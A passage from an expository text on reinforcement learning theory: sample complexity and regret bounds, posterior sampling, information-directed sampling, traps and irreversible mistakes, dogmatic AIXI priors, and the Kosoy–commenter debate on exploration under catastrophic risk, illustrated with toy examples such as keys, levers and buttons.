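The two predictions in the first step are the highest and the lowest for that policy, so if the true environment is on the list, the true value lies between them. At least one prediction is therefore wrong by at least half the difference. MERL can't count transitions as an algorithm for MDPs would, because no history ever recurs in an arbitrary environment, so it compares total rewards instead. When the third step applies, the remaining environments all give nearly the same value for every policy that could be optimal, so it hardly matters which one the agent uses.

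On the normalised scale, and without lower-order logarithms, the sample complexity of MERL is at most of the order of

N / (e²(1 − γ)) × ln²(N / (δe)).

Detecting an error of size e takes about 1/e² phases, because the average of m noisy rewards has a random error of about 1/√m. Each phase lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and up to N candidates may need removing. These quantities give the factors in the bound. For deterministic candidates, the optimistic agent's bound also grows in proportion to N.

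The constants are enormous. With ten candidates, a tolerance of 0.1, a γ of 0.99 and a δ of 0.05, the full theorem's bound is roughly a hundred trillion bad steps. The bound is useful for understanding how the number of bad steps scales, but not for predicting how many a particular agent will take.

Lattimore and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid the factor N in general. In their example, the agent has N actions, and under candidate k the k-th action is slightly better than all the others, so learning about one action reveals little about the rest. Every algorithm has a sample complexity of at least order N / (e²(1 − γ)) × ln(1/δ) in this example, which matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors.

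Like asymptotic optimality, sample complexity does not count the lasting effects of past mistakes. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some classes, agents that ruin themselves quickly therefore have the lowest sample complexity.

### Keys and digits

Suppose an agent faces a locked door and N keys. Under candidate k, only key k opens the door, and the agent starts with equal probability on every candidate. Each step gives a reward of 0 while the door is shut and 1 once it opens. Trying a wrong key rules out one candidate and leaves the others equally likely, so even the best policy needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average to open the door.

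Now suppose the keys carry binary numbers, and a display beside the door shows one digit of the right key's number at each step. Each digit rules out half of the remaining candidates, whatever the agent does.

| Keys | Average tries without the display | Steps to read the whole number |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 512.5 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | about 524,000 | 20 |

Both problems have the same prior, keys and rewards. But to guarantee an average regret below 0.01 with 1,024 keys, the agent needs an expected lifetime of about 51,000 steps without the display and only about 1,000 with it.

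When observations are noisy, the number needed still grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, N. If each observation lowers the logarithm of every rival's likelihood ratio to the truth by c on average, a typical rival's odds fall to 1/N after about ln N / c observations. For the lever that pays out with probability 0.9 or 0.5, c was 0.37 when A was true, so reducing a rival's odds to one in a million takes about 37 observations.

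In an ordinary MDP, learning about one state–action pair can rule out many candidates at once. Suppose an MDP has ten states and two actions, and each of the 20 state–action pairs leads to one of two next states. For each pair, the probabilities are either 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent doesn't know which. This gives 2²⁰ candidates, about a million. Once the agent learns which probabilities apply to one pair, it has ruled out half of them.

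The general bound for MERL does not use this structure and grows with the number of candidates, here a million. Leike cites a bound for discounted MDPs that depends instead on the number of transitions with non-zero probability, of which there are 40 here. On the normalised scale, its main factor is 40/(e²(1 − γ)). He also cites a bound on undiscounted regret after t steps of the order of DS√(At), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the average number of steps needed to get between the two states that are furthest apart. Neither bound contains the number of candidates. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that, for MDPs with S states, their approach gives a bound exponential in S, while the true dependence is at most quadratic.

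### The price of information

We can put the keys and the digits into one formula. Let r be the reward that the agent expects to lose at some step compared with an agent that knows the truth, and let g be the expected information gain of that step. Suppose that r² is at most G × g at every step, for some number G. Since the information gains add up to at most the entropy H of the prior, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the total expected loss over n steps to

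√(n × G × H).

H measures how much there is to learn, and G measures how much reward the agent loses in learning it. With a uniform prior over the N candidates, H is ln N, so any stronger dependence on N must come from G.

With 1,024 keys and no display, H is 6.93 nats. The first try loses almost one full step of reward and yields an expected 0.0077 nats of information, so G is about 129. Over 1,024 tries, the formula gives an upper bound of about 960 steps of lost reward, while the actual average loss is about 512. With the display, each step yields ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so G is 1.44 and the bound over ten steps is exactly ten steps of lost reward.

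The formula also gives a smaller value when the prior is more informative. If one of the 1,024 keys has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, H drops from 6.93 to 0.125 nats, even though the number of candidates is the same.

Any bound of this kind for posterior sampling also holds for the Bayes-optimal policy, but it limits only Bayesian regret. The usual way to get a guarantee for each candidate is to divide the bound by that candidate's prior probability, which brings back a factor of N when the prior is uniform.

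Posterior sampling sometimes takes longer than necessary to learn which candidate is true. Suppose the right key's number is in an envelope that takes one step to open. An agent that already knew the right key would not open the envelope, so no candidate's optimal policy includes opening it. Posterior sampling follows only policies that are optimal for some candidate, so it tries the keys one by one instead. A patient Bayes-optimal agent opens the envelope whenever there are more than three keys. Leike and colleagues note more generally that posterior sampling explores only along optimal policies and may never learn what other policies would bring.

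Information-directed sampling corrects this by choosing the action, or random mix of actions, with the lowest ratio of squared expected loss to expected information gain. With 1,024 keys, that ratio is about 129 for a key and 0.14 for the envelope. In *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, Hao and Lattimore (2022) analysed the rule for MDPs and derived Bayesian regret bounds that don't depend on the prior. They stress that the designer must choose what the agent should gain information about, since this choice affects the regret bound and how much computation is needed.

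Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025) studied posterior sampling in bandits where each action is a point in space and the loss is an unknown convex function of that point. In one dimension, its Bayesian regret after n steps is at most of order √n, up to logarithms. In high dimensions, they show that it can fail catastrophically. They also prove that the standard information-theoretic argument can't improve on the best known general regret bound, which is of order d^1.5 × √n in d dimensions.

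### Dimensions instead of counts

The square-root formula requires a limit on G for a whole class of environments. In *dimensional regret without resets*, Kosoy recalls her earlier bound for deterministic environments, which depends on the prior's entropy and on what she calls the class's prediction dimension. Roughly, this dimension is the length of the longest series of tests in which the earlier results never determine the next one. For the keys it is N − 1, since even after N − 2 failures the agent can't tell which of the last two is right. If the agent can read the binary digits of the right key's number one at a time, the dimension is log₂ N.

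As γ approaches 1, this bound shrinks in proportion to √(1 − γ) if the agent's life consists of episodes with resets, but only in proportion to the cube root of 1 − γ without resets. For an agent with an expected lifetime of a million steps, the square root is 0.001 and the cube root is 0.01.

A rough calculation shows where the cube root can come from. Suppose the agent draws a new candidate every T steps. Each change of policy may leave it in a bad state that takes a fixed number of steps to recover from, so the agent loses about 1/T of its reward to these changes. Longer phases reduce this loss, but the agent then follows each bad draw for more steps. By the square-root formula, the normalised loss from bad draws is about √(T(1 − γ)), ignoring the factors for entropy and dimension. The two losses balance when T is about (1 − γ)^(−1/3), and each is then about the cube root of 1 − γ. Resets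 remove the first loss because every phase starts from a given state.

Kosoy's later bound reaches the square root without resets, up to a logarithm, and covers random transitions. It applies to posterior sampling in a class of finite MDPs, where the agent knows the reward of every state but not the transition probabilities. As γ approaches 1, the Bayesian regret is at most of the order of

τ × L × √((M + 1) × R × (1 − γ) × ln(1/(1 − γ))).

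The four quantities in front describe the class:

- τ, the bias span, is the largest amount of total reward, in steps, that an informed agent can lose by starting in the worst state and not in the best one.
- L, the local dimension, is the number of independent directions in which the candidates' predictions vary at a single state–action pair, counted as vectors.
- M, the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, measures how fast the number of distinguishable candidates grows as the agent looks more closely. For a finite class it is 0.
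- R is a version of the "eluder dimension" of Russo and Van Roy. It is the length of the longest series of state–action pairs in which two candidates can nearly agree on all the earlier pairs and still differ on the next.

In the MDP with ten states, L is 2, M is 0 and R is at most 20, because R never exceeds the number of state–action pairs. The factor L√R is therefore below 9, even with a million candidates. At any fixed γ, the number of candidates still enters through its logarithm, but that term becomes negligible as γ approaches 1.

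The bound is weaker if we know only the size of the class, N. L can then be as large as N, and Kosoy's limit on R is N(N − 1)/2, so L√R could be as high as 67 for ten unrelated candidates. Kosoy isn't sure whether the quadratic limit on R is the best possible.

The bound also requires τ to be finite, which is a strong assumption. It means that within each candidate environment, every state has the same long-run optimal value, so the agent can never lose any of that value, even by bad luck. Unlike the earlier bound, this one doesn't improve when the prior has low entropy. Kosoy accepts this because she considers the dependence on γ more important.

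### Logarithmic regret, and regret that stops growing

All these rates allow for the worst environment in a class, but regret in a particular environment can grow much more slowly. *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Gopalan and Mannor, 2014) studies MDPs in which an unknown parameter determines all the transition probabilities. In its motivating example, an agent chooses whether to serve a queue at a fast or a slow rate without knowing how often packets arrive. Every change in the queue's length is evidence about the arrival rate, so the agent needs only a few observations to learn this rate, however many states the queue has.

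Their agent draws a new parameter each time it returns to the starting state. They prove that, with high probability, the number of steps at which it takes a suboptimal action grows only in proportion to ln T over T steps. The prior is only a tool here, and the result concerns a fixed true environment. It rests on several assumptions:

- Under every policy that the agent might adopt, the true environment keeps returning to the starting state.
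- The logarithm of the ratio between true and candidate transition probabilities stays within fixed limits.
- The true environment has a single best policy, which the authors assume only for convenience.
- The prior gives enough weight to parameters near the truth, and the posterior probability of following the best policy doesn't fall arbitrarily close to 0.

The factor in front of ln T depends on how well the data from each policy distinguish the candidates. The candidates that matter most generate the same data as the true environment under its optimal policy, but have a different optimal policy themselves. As long as the agent acts optimally, it gets no evidence against them.

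In the example with two random levers, A is such a candidate when B is true. The second lever is then the better one, and it pays out equally often under both candidates, so only pulls of the first lever provide evidence against A. Each one multiplies A's odds by about e^(−0.51) = 0.6 on a typical run. Suppose the agent draws a candidate at every step. After k pulls of the first lever, it waits about e^(0.51k) steps for the next one, so the number of these wrong pulls in T steps is roughly ln(0.51T)/0.51, or about 12 in the first thousand steps and 26 in the first million. Each wrong pull loses 0.1, so the agent loses about 2.6 in total over a million steps.

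When A is true, the best lever is also the informative one, so pulling it keeps producing evidence against B. With probability 1, the agent makes only finitely many wrong pulls. Total regret can stay bounded forever if the best policy for the true environment keeps producing evidence against every candidate that recommends a different policy. The pricing policies of Harrison and colleagues use the same principle, avoiding the uninformative price to keep the expected loss below a constant.

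Under posterior sampling, total regret stays bounded in each lifetime, but its average over lifetimes still grows like ln T. The odds favoring B over A reach K with probability about 1/K, and the agent then needs about K steps to draw A again. Longer delays are therefore proportionally rarer, so delays of every size add similar amounts to the average.

When B is true, no sensible learner can keep its regret bounded. To do so, it would have to stop pulling the first lever after finitely many pulls. The results that made it stop could also occur if A were true, with a smaller but positive probability. It would then lose 0.3 per step forever, so its average regret under A would grow in proportion to T. To be able to correct this mistake, the learner has to keep trying the first lever occasionally, which makes its regret under B grow logarithmically.

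If transitions and rewards are both deterministic under every candidate, one failed prediction rules a candidate out for good. In MDPs where each mistake loses a bounded amount of reward, the optimistic agent's total regret then stays bounded, because there are only finitely many candidates to rule out. Deterministic transitions alone are not enough. Tranos and Proutiere (2021), in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, prove logarithmic lower bounds on regret in such MDPs. The two levers are a simple example, since the agent's state never changes but the random rewards keep it from ruling out a false candidate.

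We can compare these results with the bounds in γ by taking an agent's lifetime to be T = 1/(1 − γ) steps and dividing its total regret by T.

| Total regret after T steps | Normalised regret | Value for a lifetime of a million steps, with all constants set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 1 − γ | 0.000001 |
| ln T | (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) | 0.000014 |
| √T | (1 − γ)^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| T^(2/3) | (1 − γ)^(1/3) | 0.01 |

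Hutter's rate for ergodic MDPs belongs in the last row.

### Short programs with long constants

Even when the list of candidates is long, a prior that favours simple environments puts most of its weight on a few of them. AIXI's prior does this by giving each environment a probability of about 2 to the minus the length of its shortest program. Kosoy argues that the regret bound for such a prior remains very weak, even if we remove all environments with traps.

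Her reason is that a short template can hold a long constant. Hard-coding an n-bit code b into a template P, such as "a door that opens to one code", gives 2ⁿ possible programs. Each has a probability of about 2^(−|P|−n), where |P| is the length of the template, so their total probability is about 2^(−|P|). If the template is short, this total is substantial however large n is. Regret compares the agent with one that knows the true environment, including all n bits of the code. If the agent has to guess the whole code at once, it faces the problem of the keys with N = 2ⁿ.

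This greatly increases Bayesian regret. Suppose that, within the template, codes of length n have a combined probability of 1/(n(n + 1)). An agent with a lifetime of a million steps has little chance of finding codes much longer than 20 bits. Codes of 20 bits or more have a combined probability of 1/20, so the agent loses roughly 5 per cent of the reward available within the template. To halve this loss, it would need to find codes of up to 40 bits, which takes about a trillion steps.

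Kosoy proposes changing the rival. The definition of regret depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses, and we don't have to treat every code as a separate one. She borrows an idea from algorithmic statistics, which splits the shortest description of an object into a program and the data fed to it. Among the splits whose total length is close to the minimum, we choose the one with the shortest program. She calls this program the "sophisticated core" and groups together all environments that share it. The new rival knows the core but not the data. In the door example, it knows that some code opens the door, but it has to search for the code just as the learner does.

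With this definition, the agent's regret on long codes becomes small, because the rival does no better. Low regret then shows only that the agent collects nearly as much reward as one that started out knowing the general pattern, and no longer that it collects nearly as much as the environment allows. Kosoy proposes the grouping and describes finding explicit bounds for such priors as an interesting open problem.

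## What goes wrong when a mistake can be permanent?

Every rate of shrinking regret described so far depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. If one action can permanently lower its reward, regret may not shrink even with only two candidate environments, and making the agent more patient doesn't help.

### Two buttons

An agent has to press a red or a blue button at its first step. Under candidate X, red brings a reward of 1 at every step for the rest of the agent's life, and blue brings 0. Under candidate Y, the rewards are swapped. Nothing the agent does later changes its reward.

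An agent that knew the truth would have a value of 1 in either environment. Any other policy presses red with some probability q, so its value is q under X and 1 − q under Y. Therefore

regret under X + regret under Y = (1 − q) + q = 1,

and at least one of the two regrets is 1/2 or more. The discount factor γ doesn't appear in this calculation, so the result holds however patient the agent is. Choosing a button by a fair coin gives a regret of exactly 1/2 in both environments, and no policy has a lower maximum. The class is not learnable, although each environment would be learnable on its own. Adding more candidates can't help either, because the agent would still have to do well in both X and Y.

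Kosoy gives a version in which the agent starts in a good state and stays there until it takes the wrong action, which moves it permanently to a state with no reward. The two environments differ in which action is wrong. Here too, every learner's regret grows in proportion to its horizon in at least one of the environments.

In the two-button problem, the first reward reveals the true environment. From the second step on, the agent's beliefs are correct and its future value is the best achievable from its position, so even a ruined agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. Unlike the safe-lever agent, which failed because it never learned which candidate was true, this agent learns it immediately, but only after making a choice it can't undo.

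Suppose the prior is 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y. The Bayes-optimal agent presses blue. Its regret is 1 under X and 0 under Y, so its Bayesian regret is 0.4. A policy that presses red with probability q has a Bayesian regret of 0.4 + 0.2q, which is at least 0.4. The value-difference inequality still holds, but it only bounds the agent's regret under X by 0.4/0.4 = 1, a bound that every policy satisfies.

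### A test before the choice

Now suppose the agent can consult a meter before choosing. Each reading takes one step, gives no reward and points to the good button with probability 0.9 under either candidate. With the same prior, a reading of "red" raises the probability of X from 0.4 to 0.86, and a reading of "blue" raises the probability of Y from 0.6 to 0.93. The agent's best choice is to follow the meter in both cases, so a single reading cuts its chance of a fatal choice from 0.4 to 0.1.

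If the errors are independent, the agent can take several readings and follow the majority. If it takes n readings and then makes a fatal choice with probability f, its regret in either candidate environment is 1 − γⁿ(1 − f).

| Readings | Chance of a fatal choice | Regret at γ = 0.99 | Regret at γ = 0.999 | Regret at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
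| 5 | 0.0086 | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 7 | 0.0027 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

A more patient agent loses a smaller share of value to each reading, so it can take more of them. If the number of readings grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ), the chance of a fatal choice and the share of value lost to reading the meter both tend to 0 as γ approaches 1. The class is therefore learnable, and the Bayes-optimal policies learn it for any positive prior. Both environments still contain a fatal button, but the original problem was unlearnable because the agent had to act before it had any evidence.

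The agent's evidence can be measured by d, the total variation distance between the distributions X and Y predict for its observations before it presses a button. The probability of a fatal choice in X plus the probability of one in Y is at least 1 − d. Without the meter, d is 0 and the sum is 1. With one reading, d is 0.8 and the sum is at least 0.2, a minimum the agent attains by following the meter. If a deadline limits the agent to five readings, d is at most 0.983, and no policy can keep both probabilities below 0.0085. The class is then unlearnable again, though the unavoidable regret is small.

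The readings also have to be independent. Suppose instead that the meter has a 10 per cent chance of being wired backwards, which makes every reading wrong. There are now four candidates, and two of them, X with a working meter and Y with a backwards one, produce the same readings until the agent presses a button. For this pair d is 0, so the agent learns no more from a thousand readings than from one.

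If no test is available, the agent may still be able to refrain from acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandit problems in which some actions cause irreparable harm and a learner without outside help may abstain. The paper represents such harm by rewards with no lower limit, so its results don't fit the scale from 0 to 1, and a single action can have infinite expected regret. Ordinary bandit algorithms can ignore risk when they explore only because the expected regret of any one action is bounded. The paper proves two impossibility results about when caution is necessary and how much it can achieve. It also gives a cautious algorithm whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the learner's inputs come from a fixed distribution.

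### What exactly is a trap?

Kosoy defines traps by the actions that lead into them. In a finite MDP, let Q(s, a, γ) be the highest value the agent can get from state s if it takes action a first, with discount factor γ. As γ tends to 1, this value approaches a limit Q⁰(s, a). The actions with the highest limit in a state are safe there. Any other action enters a trap, because it loses value that even an infinitely patient agent can't recover. Every state has at least one safe action, because some action must have the highest limit.

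Under X, Q⁰ is 1 for the red button and 0 for the blue one, so pressing blue enters a trap. The definition uses expected value, so an action that ruins the agent with probability 0.01 and is otherwise harmless counts as entering a trap even when it does no harm, because it lowers the long-run value from 1 to 0.99.

An agent can avoid every trap and still perform poorly. In a bandit, no lever is a trap because the agent can always switch, so even an agent that pulls the worst lever forever never enters a trap.

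The definition depends only on the limit, so it doesn't account for how long a recovery takes. It also excludes losses that would have happened anyway. The table shows how much reward each of three mistakes takes from an agent that would otherwise earn 1 per step.

| Mistake | Loss at γ = 0.99 | Loss at γ = 0.999 | Loss at γ = 0.9999 | Loss in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling into a pit that takes 1,000 unrewarded steps to leave | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0 |
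| Damage that lowers every later reward by 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Smashing a machine that has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking at each step anyway | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |

Only the second mistake enters a trap, but at γ = 0.99 the agent loses practically all of its discounted reward by falling into the pit and a tenth of it through the damage. The definition has a different problem in the machine example. The machine eventually breaks under every policy, so the long-run value is always 0, and even smashing the machine on the first day counts as safe.

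For an agent with a fixed γ, an action can therefore be more or less of a trap. We can call an action a trap if it loses a substantial share of the agent's value, but we have to choose the threshold, and whether a given action meets it depends on γ.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) finds a similar gradation in deep reinforcement learning. It tests learners near a hazard that pulls them inward and varies how hard the hazard is to escape. As escape became harder, the hazard captured all the learners without resets, including some that learn a second policy for recovering from their own deviations, some that obey safety constraints and some that try to roll back their actions. Learners with resets kept learning. The recovery policies worked as long as deviations were easy to reverse, but failed where the pull was stronger than any force the learner could exert. None of these methods works from a short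 list of candidate environments, so the benchmark can't measure what a learner with a well-informed prior would achieve.

### The best bet and the prior behind it

In an unlearnable class, the Bayes-optimal policy still has the highest prior-weighted value, which is 0.6 in the example with two buttons and no meter. If the prior matches the real frequencies, six out of ten agents that follow this policy get the full reward, and no other policy does better on average.

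But regret is no longer guaranteed to vanish for every positive prior. With the two buttons, an agent that gives X a probability of 0.49 presses blue, and one that gives it 0.51 presses red. One of them loses everything, and neither receives any data before choosing that could have corrected its prior.

Leike and Hutter use a first action with permanent consequences to show that an AIXI agent that is optimal under one prior can be nearly the worst possible under another. For an AIXI agent with any prior, they construct a second prior that puts almost all its weight on one environment. In that environment, the agent's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Under the second prior, the agent's value is therefore close to 0, while the best policy's value is close to 1.

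A trap that exists only in the agent's prior can also do lasting damage. In the safe-lever example, the safe lever always gives 0.6, and the risky lever always gives 1 under A and 0 under B. Suppose we add a candidate C, under which the first pull of the risky lever ends all reward forever. Let c be the prior of C, and let B remain nine times as probable as A. Testing the risky lever then has a value of at most

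(1 − c) × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.64 × (1 − c).

If c is above 0.0625, this is less than 0.6, and the agent never tests the lever at any γ. Pulling the safe lever gives no evidence against C, so C's probability never falls. If A is true, the disaster can't happen, but the agent has a regret of 0.4 forever because it considers the disaster possible, though unlikely.

Adding C makes a learnable class unlearnable. Let w be the average share of the total discount weight remaining when a policy first tests the risky lever. The policy's regret is at least 0.4(1 − w) under A and 0.6w under C, so for every γ at least one of the two is 0.24 or more. A learner that assumes C is false risks ruin if it is wrong, and one that allows for C may needlessly give up 0.4 per step.

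### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter prove that a prior with enough weight on a permanent disaster can make a Bayes-optimal agent follow almost any policy. They start with any computable policy π, an ordinary AIXI prior with mixture environment ξ, and a small number ε. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates from π. The dogmatic prior gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a weight of ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.95 and 0.05 when ε = 0.05.

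The proof has three steps:

1. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so their weights never change.
2. Following π has the same value under the dogmatic prior as under the ordinary one.
3. Departing from π brings nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from it, and deviates only when it has almost nothing to lose. For example, if an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and π gets every third bit right, the dogmatic agent also gets a third of them right, fewer than it would by guessing at random. In an MDP, it can stay in any loop that gives some reward. An agent with a one-step horizon is immune in the prediction task because it ignores losses after the next reward.

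This construction relies on AIXI's class containing its own mixture, which a finite list usually doesn't. Leike later adapted the proof to classes that don't contain their mixture. He pairs each environment with a copy that behaves identically under π but gives zero reward after any departure from π, and he gives the copy a much higher prior. The copies must already be in the class. Reweighting A and B alone can't make the safe-lever agent expect a disaster, because neither candidate contains one. Ergodic MDPs are also an exception when the agent's horizon grows without limit.

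Dogmatic priors are hard to rule out as unnatural. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure the length of an environment's program. If we call two languages close when each can run the other's programs with a short translator, a dogmatic language can be close to an ordinary one. With ε = 0.05, the dogmatic language needs only five extra bits to run the ordinary language's programs. In the other direction, most of the translator's length goes to describing the ordinary language, π and ε. Leike and Hutter consider these languages unnatural, but they point out that limiting the length of translators only moves the problem to the choice of a reference language.

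### Agents that try everything

The exploration rules that make an agent eventually act optimally don't exclude an action because of a small prior probability of disaster. In the example with A, B and C, the optimistic agent picks A, which offers the highest reward, and pulls the risky lever at once, even if C has a prior of 0.99. If C is true, the agent's regret is 0.6, yet from the second step onwards its future value equals the best still achievable. A posterior sampling agent takes longer, but with probability 1 it eventually draws A and ruins itself.

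Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who designed the Inquisitive agent, proved that this problem is general in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and assume that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment (the No Heaven Assumption). Under this assumption, if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan of any fixed length from that situation infinitely often.

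To see why, suppose the agent completes some plan exactly n times and then never again. Consider a second environment that behaves like the true one until the plan's next completion and gives a reward of 1 forever after. This environment is computable, so the agent must eventually act optimally there too. But the agent never completes the plan again, so it has the same experiences in both environments, and its value stays below 1 by some fixed amount. Whenever it is one action away from completing the plan, the best achievable value in the second environment is 1, so the agent falls short of the optimum by at least that amount. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The full proof extends the plan by one action at a time to ensure that the agent comes within one action of completing it infinitely often.

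If some of these recurring situations offer a plan that destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1 per cent, the agent's chance of surviving 500 separate attempts is below 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is 0. With probability 1, the agent is therefore either destroyed or eventually stops getting such opportunities. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. They leave "destroyed" undefined, since the theorem holds for any event.

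The same provably holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents when the opportunities occur in a positive share of all steps. Posterior sampling, BayesExp and the Inquisitive agent all try everything in this sense, even without the No Heaven Assumption.

The proof needs a class of environments in which an enormous reward could follow any number of repetitions. A finite class contains only finitely many such possibilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the optimistic agent stops testing after finitely many eliminations. This gives little protection, because in the example with C a single test is enough to cause permanent harm.

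Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to take these risks but doesn't penalize the resulting damage, because even the best policy does badly in a trap. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into a trap where the optimal policy is simple and the rewards are low. They add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

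Given the theorem, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* considers it reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to stop exploring, as such an agent does with the lever that might start giving reward at some unknown step. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not jump, although it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

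### Vanishing regret or the best bet?

Kosoy and a commenter on her research agenda disagreed about what a good agent should achieve when traps are possible. Kosoy wanted the agent's regret to tend to 0 in each environment as γ tends to 1. The commenter preferred an agent that maximises expected reward under a well-chosen prior, with no guarantee for each environment. If the class of environments is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies meet both standards, so the choice matters only when the class is unlearnable.

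Kosoy asked the commenter which assumption would rule out one of the two environments in a version of the two-button problem. The commenter answered that neither should be ruled out, and that the sensible response was to stop requiring regret to vanish. An agent can't guide a civilisation by trying everything. If an agent using posterior sampling assigns a 5 per cent probability to a candidate environment in which nuclear war is beneficial, it has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war in each phase, or 64 per cent within 20 phases if the posterior doesn't change. People have avoided such disasters by thinking about them in advance, as they did with nuclear deterrence.

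This example counts against posterior sampling more than against Kosoy's criterion. As she pointed out, her limit is in γ, not in time, so it includes the full loss from an early disaster. A learner that starts a war by acting on a hypothesis with 5 per cent probability does not have vanishing regret if the truth lies in the other 95 per cent.

Kosoy had two main reasons for keeping the stronger demand. The first was that human intelligence evolved in a narrow range of surroundings and still got people to the moon. She thought a theory of intelligence should explain why this was more than a lucky match between a prior and a world. The commenter replied that there was no coincidence to explain, because evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work. Her second reason was what she called Bayesian paranoia. An agent with a simple prior may find it plausible that raising its left arm leads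 to disaster, and so never raise it or learn whether the fear was justified. She argued that some optimism is part of rationality and has a good record. The first people to experiment with electricity or chemical reactions knew too little physics to rule out a catastrophe, but they went ahead.

That record is weak evidence because only a civilisation that survived its experiments can look back on them, so we would see a good record whether or not the optimism was justified. But the dogmatic priors support Kosoy's worry, since they show that a Bayes-optimal agent can do as badly as almost any policy.

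As a compromise, she proposed assuming that the agent can learn about the environment's traps before it meets them. In her sketch, a weak learner explores first, with only a small chance per step of falling into a trap. More powerful learners then take over in turn, each using what the previous one found to keep its own risk small. If the first learner's risk is one in a million per step and it runs for 10,000 steps, its total risk is at most 1 per cent. The two buttons with the meter fit her assumption, because the agent can safely read the meter to learn which button to avoid.

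Kosoy herself noted that every learnable class already satisfies such an assumption, because we can take the successful learner as the first layer. Unless we restrict that layer, for example by limiting its computing power, the assumption may mean only that the class is learnable. The commenter objected that our world probably doesn't have this form, since exploring it fully would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence, and that an algorithm that is safe only in favourable worlds is not safe to run in ours. Kosoy answered that we have already learned from the earlier layers to avoid such a war, so exploring the present layer needn't include it.

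She also suggested building the optimism into the prior. The new weight of each environment is proportional to

(original prior) × e^(−β × regret),

where β sets the degree of optimism. The regret is that of an agent which is Bayes-optimal for the new prior, apart from some random errors. We can try this on the two buttons without the meter, leaving out the errors and setting β to 5. If the agent presses blue, its regret under X is 1, and the weight of X falls from 0.4 to about 0.004, which makes blue the Bayes-optimal choice. But if it presses red, the weight of Y falls from 0.6 to 0.01, and red is Bayes-optimal. Both solutions are consistent, and in both the agent is almost certain that it has chosen well, without any evidence.

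The commenter made a similar objection, calling the formula a hack because it assumes without justification that things will turn out well. A better assumption would come from known features of the world. Physical laws are the same everywhere, most effects of a local action stay local or fade, and small things often resemble large ones, so a city can serve as a model for a nation. These regularities let an agent learn about a large danger from a small, harmless case. Kosoy found these principles reasonable, but neither Kosoy nor the commenter turned them into a theorem.

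Kosoy also noted in these discussions that the failure depends on how we divide the agent's uncertainty. We can merge X and Y into one environment, in which the blue button turns out well with probability 0.6 and the red one with probability 0.4. The Bayes-optimal agent still presses blue and expects 0.6, but its regret falls from 0.4 to 0, because the rival that knows this environment can't predict the outcome either. She concluded that we can't realistically promise an agent that deals with every trap, but we can aim for one that acts optimally given our own beliefs. This comes close to the commenter's position, although computing the optimal action is hard. Kosoy still wanted regret bounds, because a human advisor may know where the traps are, and a bound can guarantee that the agent learns what the advisor knows about them.

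## How hard is it to compute the Bayes-optimal policy?

Computing the Bayes-optimal policy can take far more work than finding the best policy for each candidate separately, because the agent also has to plan for what it might learn. If no candidate contains a trap, a rule that takes much less computation does almost as well once γ is close to 1. If candidates can contain traps, there is probably no fast method that comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy's performance for every list of candidates.

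### Planning over states and posteriors

A mixture of MDPs becomes an MDP if we add the posterior to the state, though it is not one in the original states alone. The agent can then treat two histories alike if they end in the same state with the same posterior. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, call a state paired with a posterior a hyperstate, and study the case of a finite list of known MDPs that includes the true one.

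Let V(s, p) be the highest value the agent can expect in state s with posterior p. Then

V(s, p) = max over actions a of [(1 − γ) × r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′) × V(s′, p′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′) is the average of the candidates' transition probabilities, weighted by p, and p′ is the posterior after the agent sees s′. The value of information enters only through the change from p to p′. An agent that kept p fixed in this formula would never give up reward for a test.

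The calculation is easy when few posteriors are possible. In the safe-lever example, A's probability can only be 0.1, 0 or 1, so one line of algebra was enough. In general, each combination of action and observation leads to a new branch. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4²⁰, or about 10¹², histories of 20 steps. At a γ of 0.99, the effective horizon is 459 steps, which gives about 10²⁷⁶ histories.

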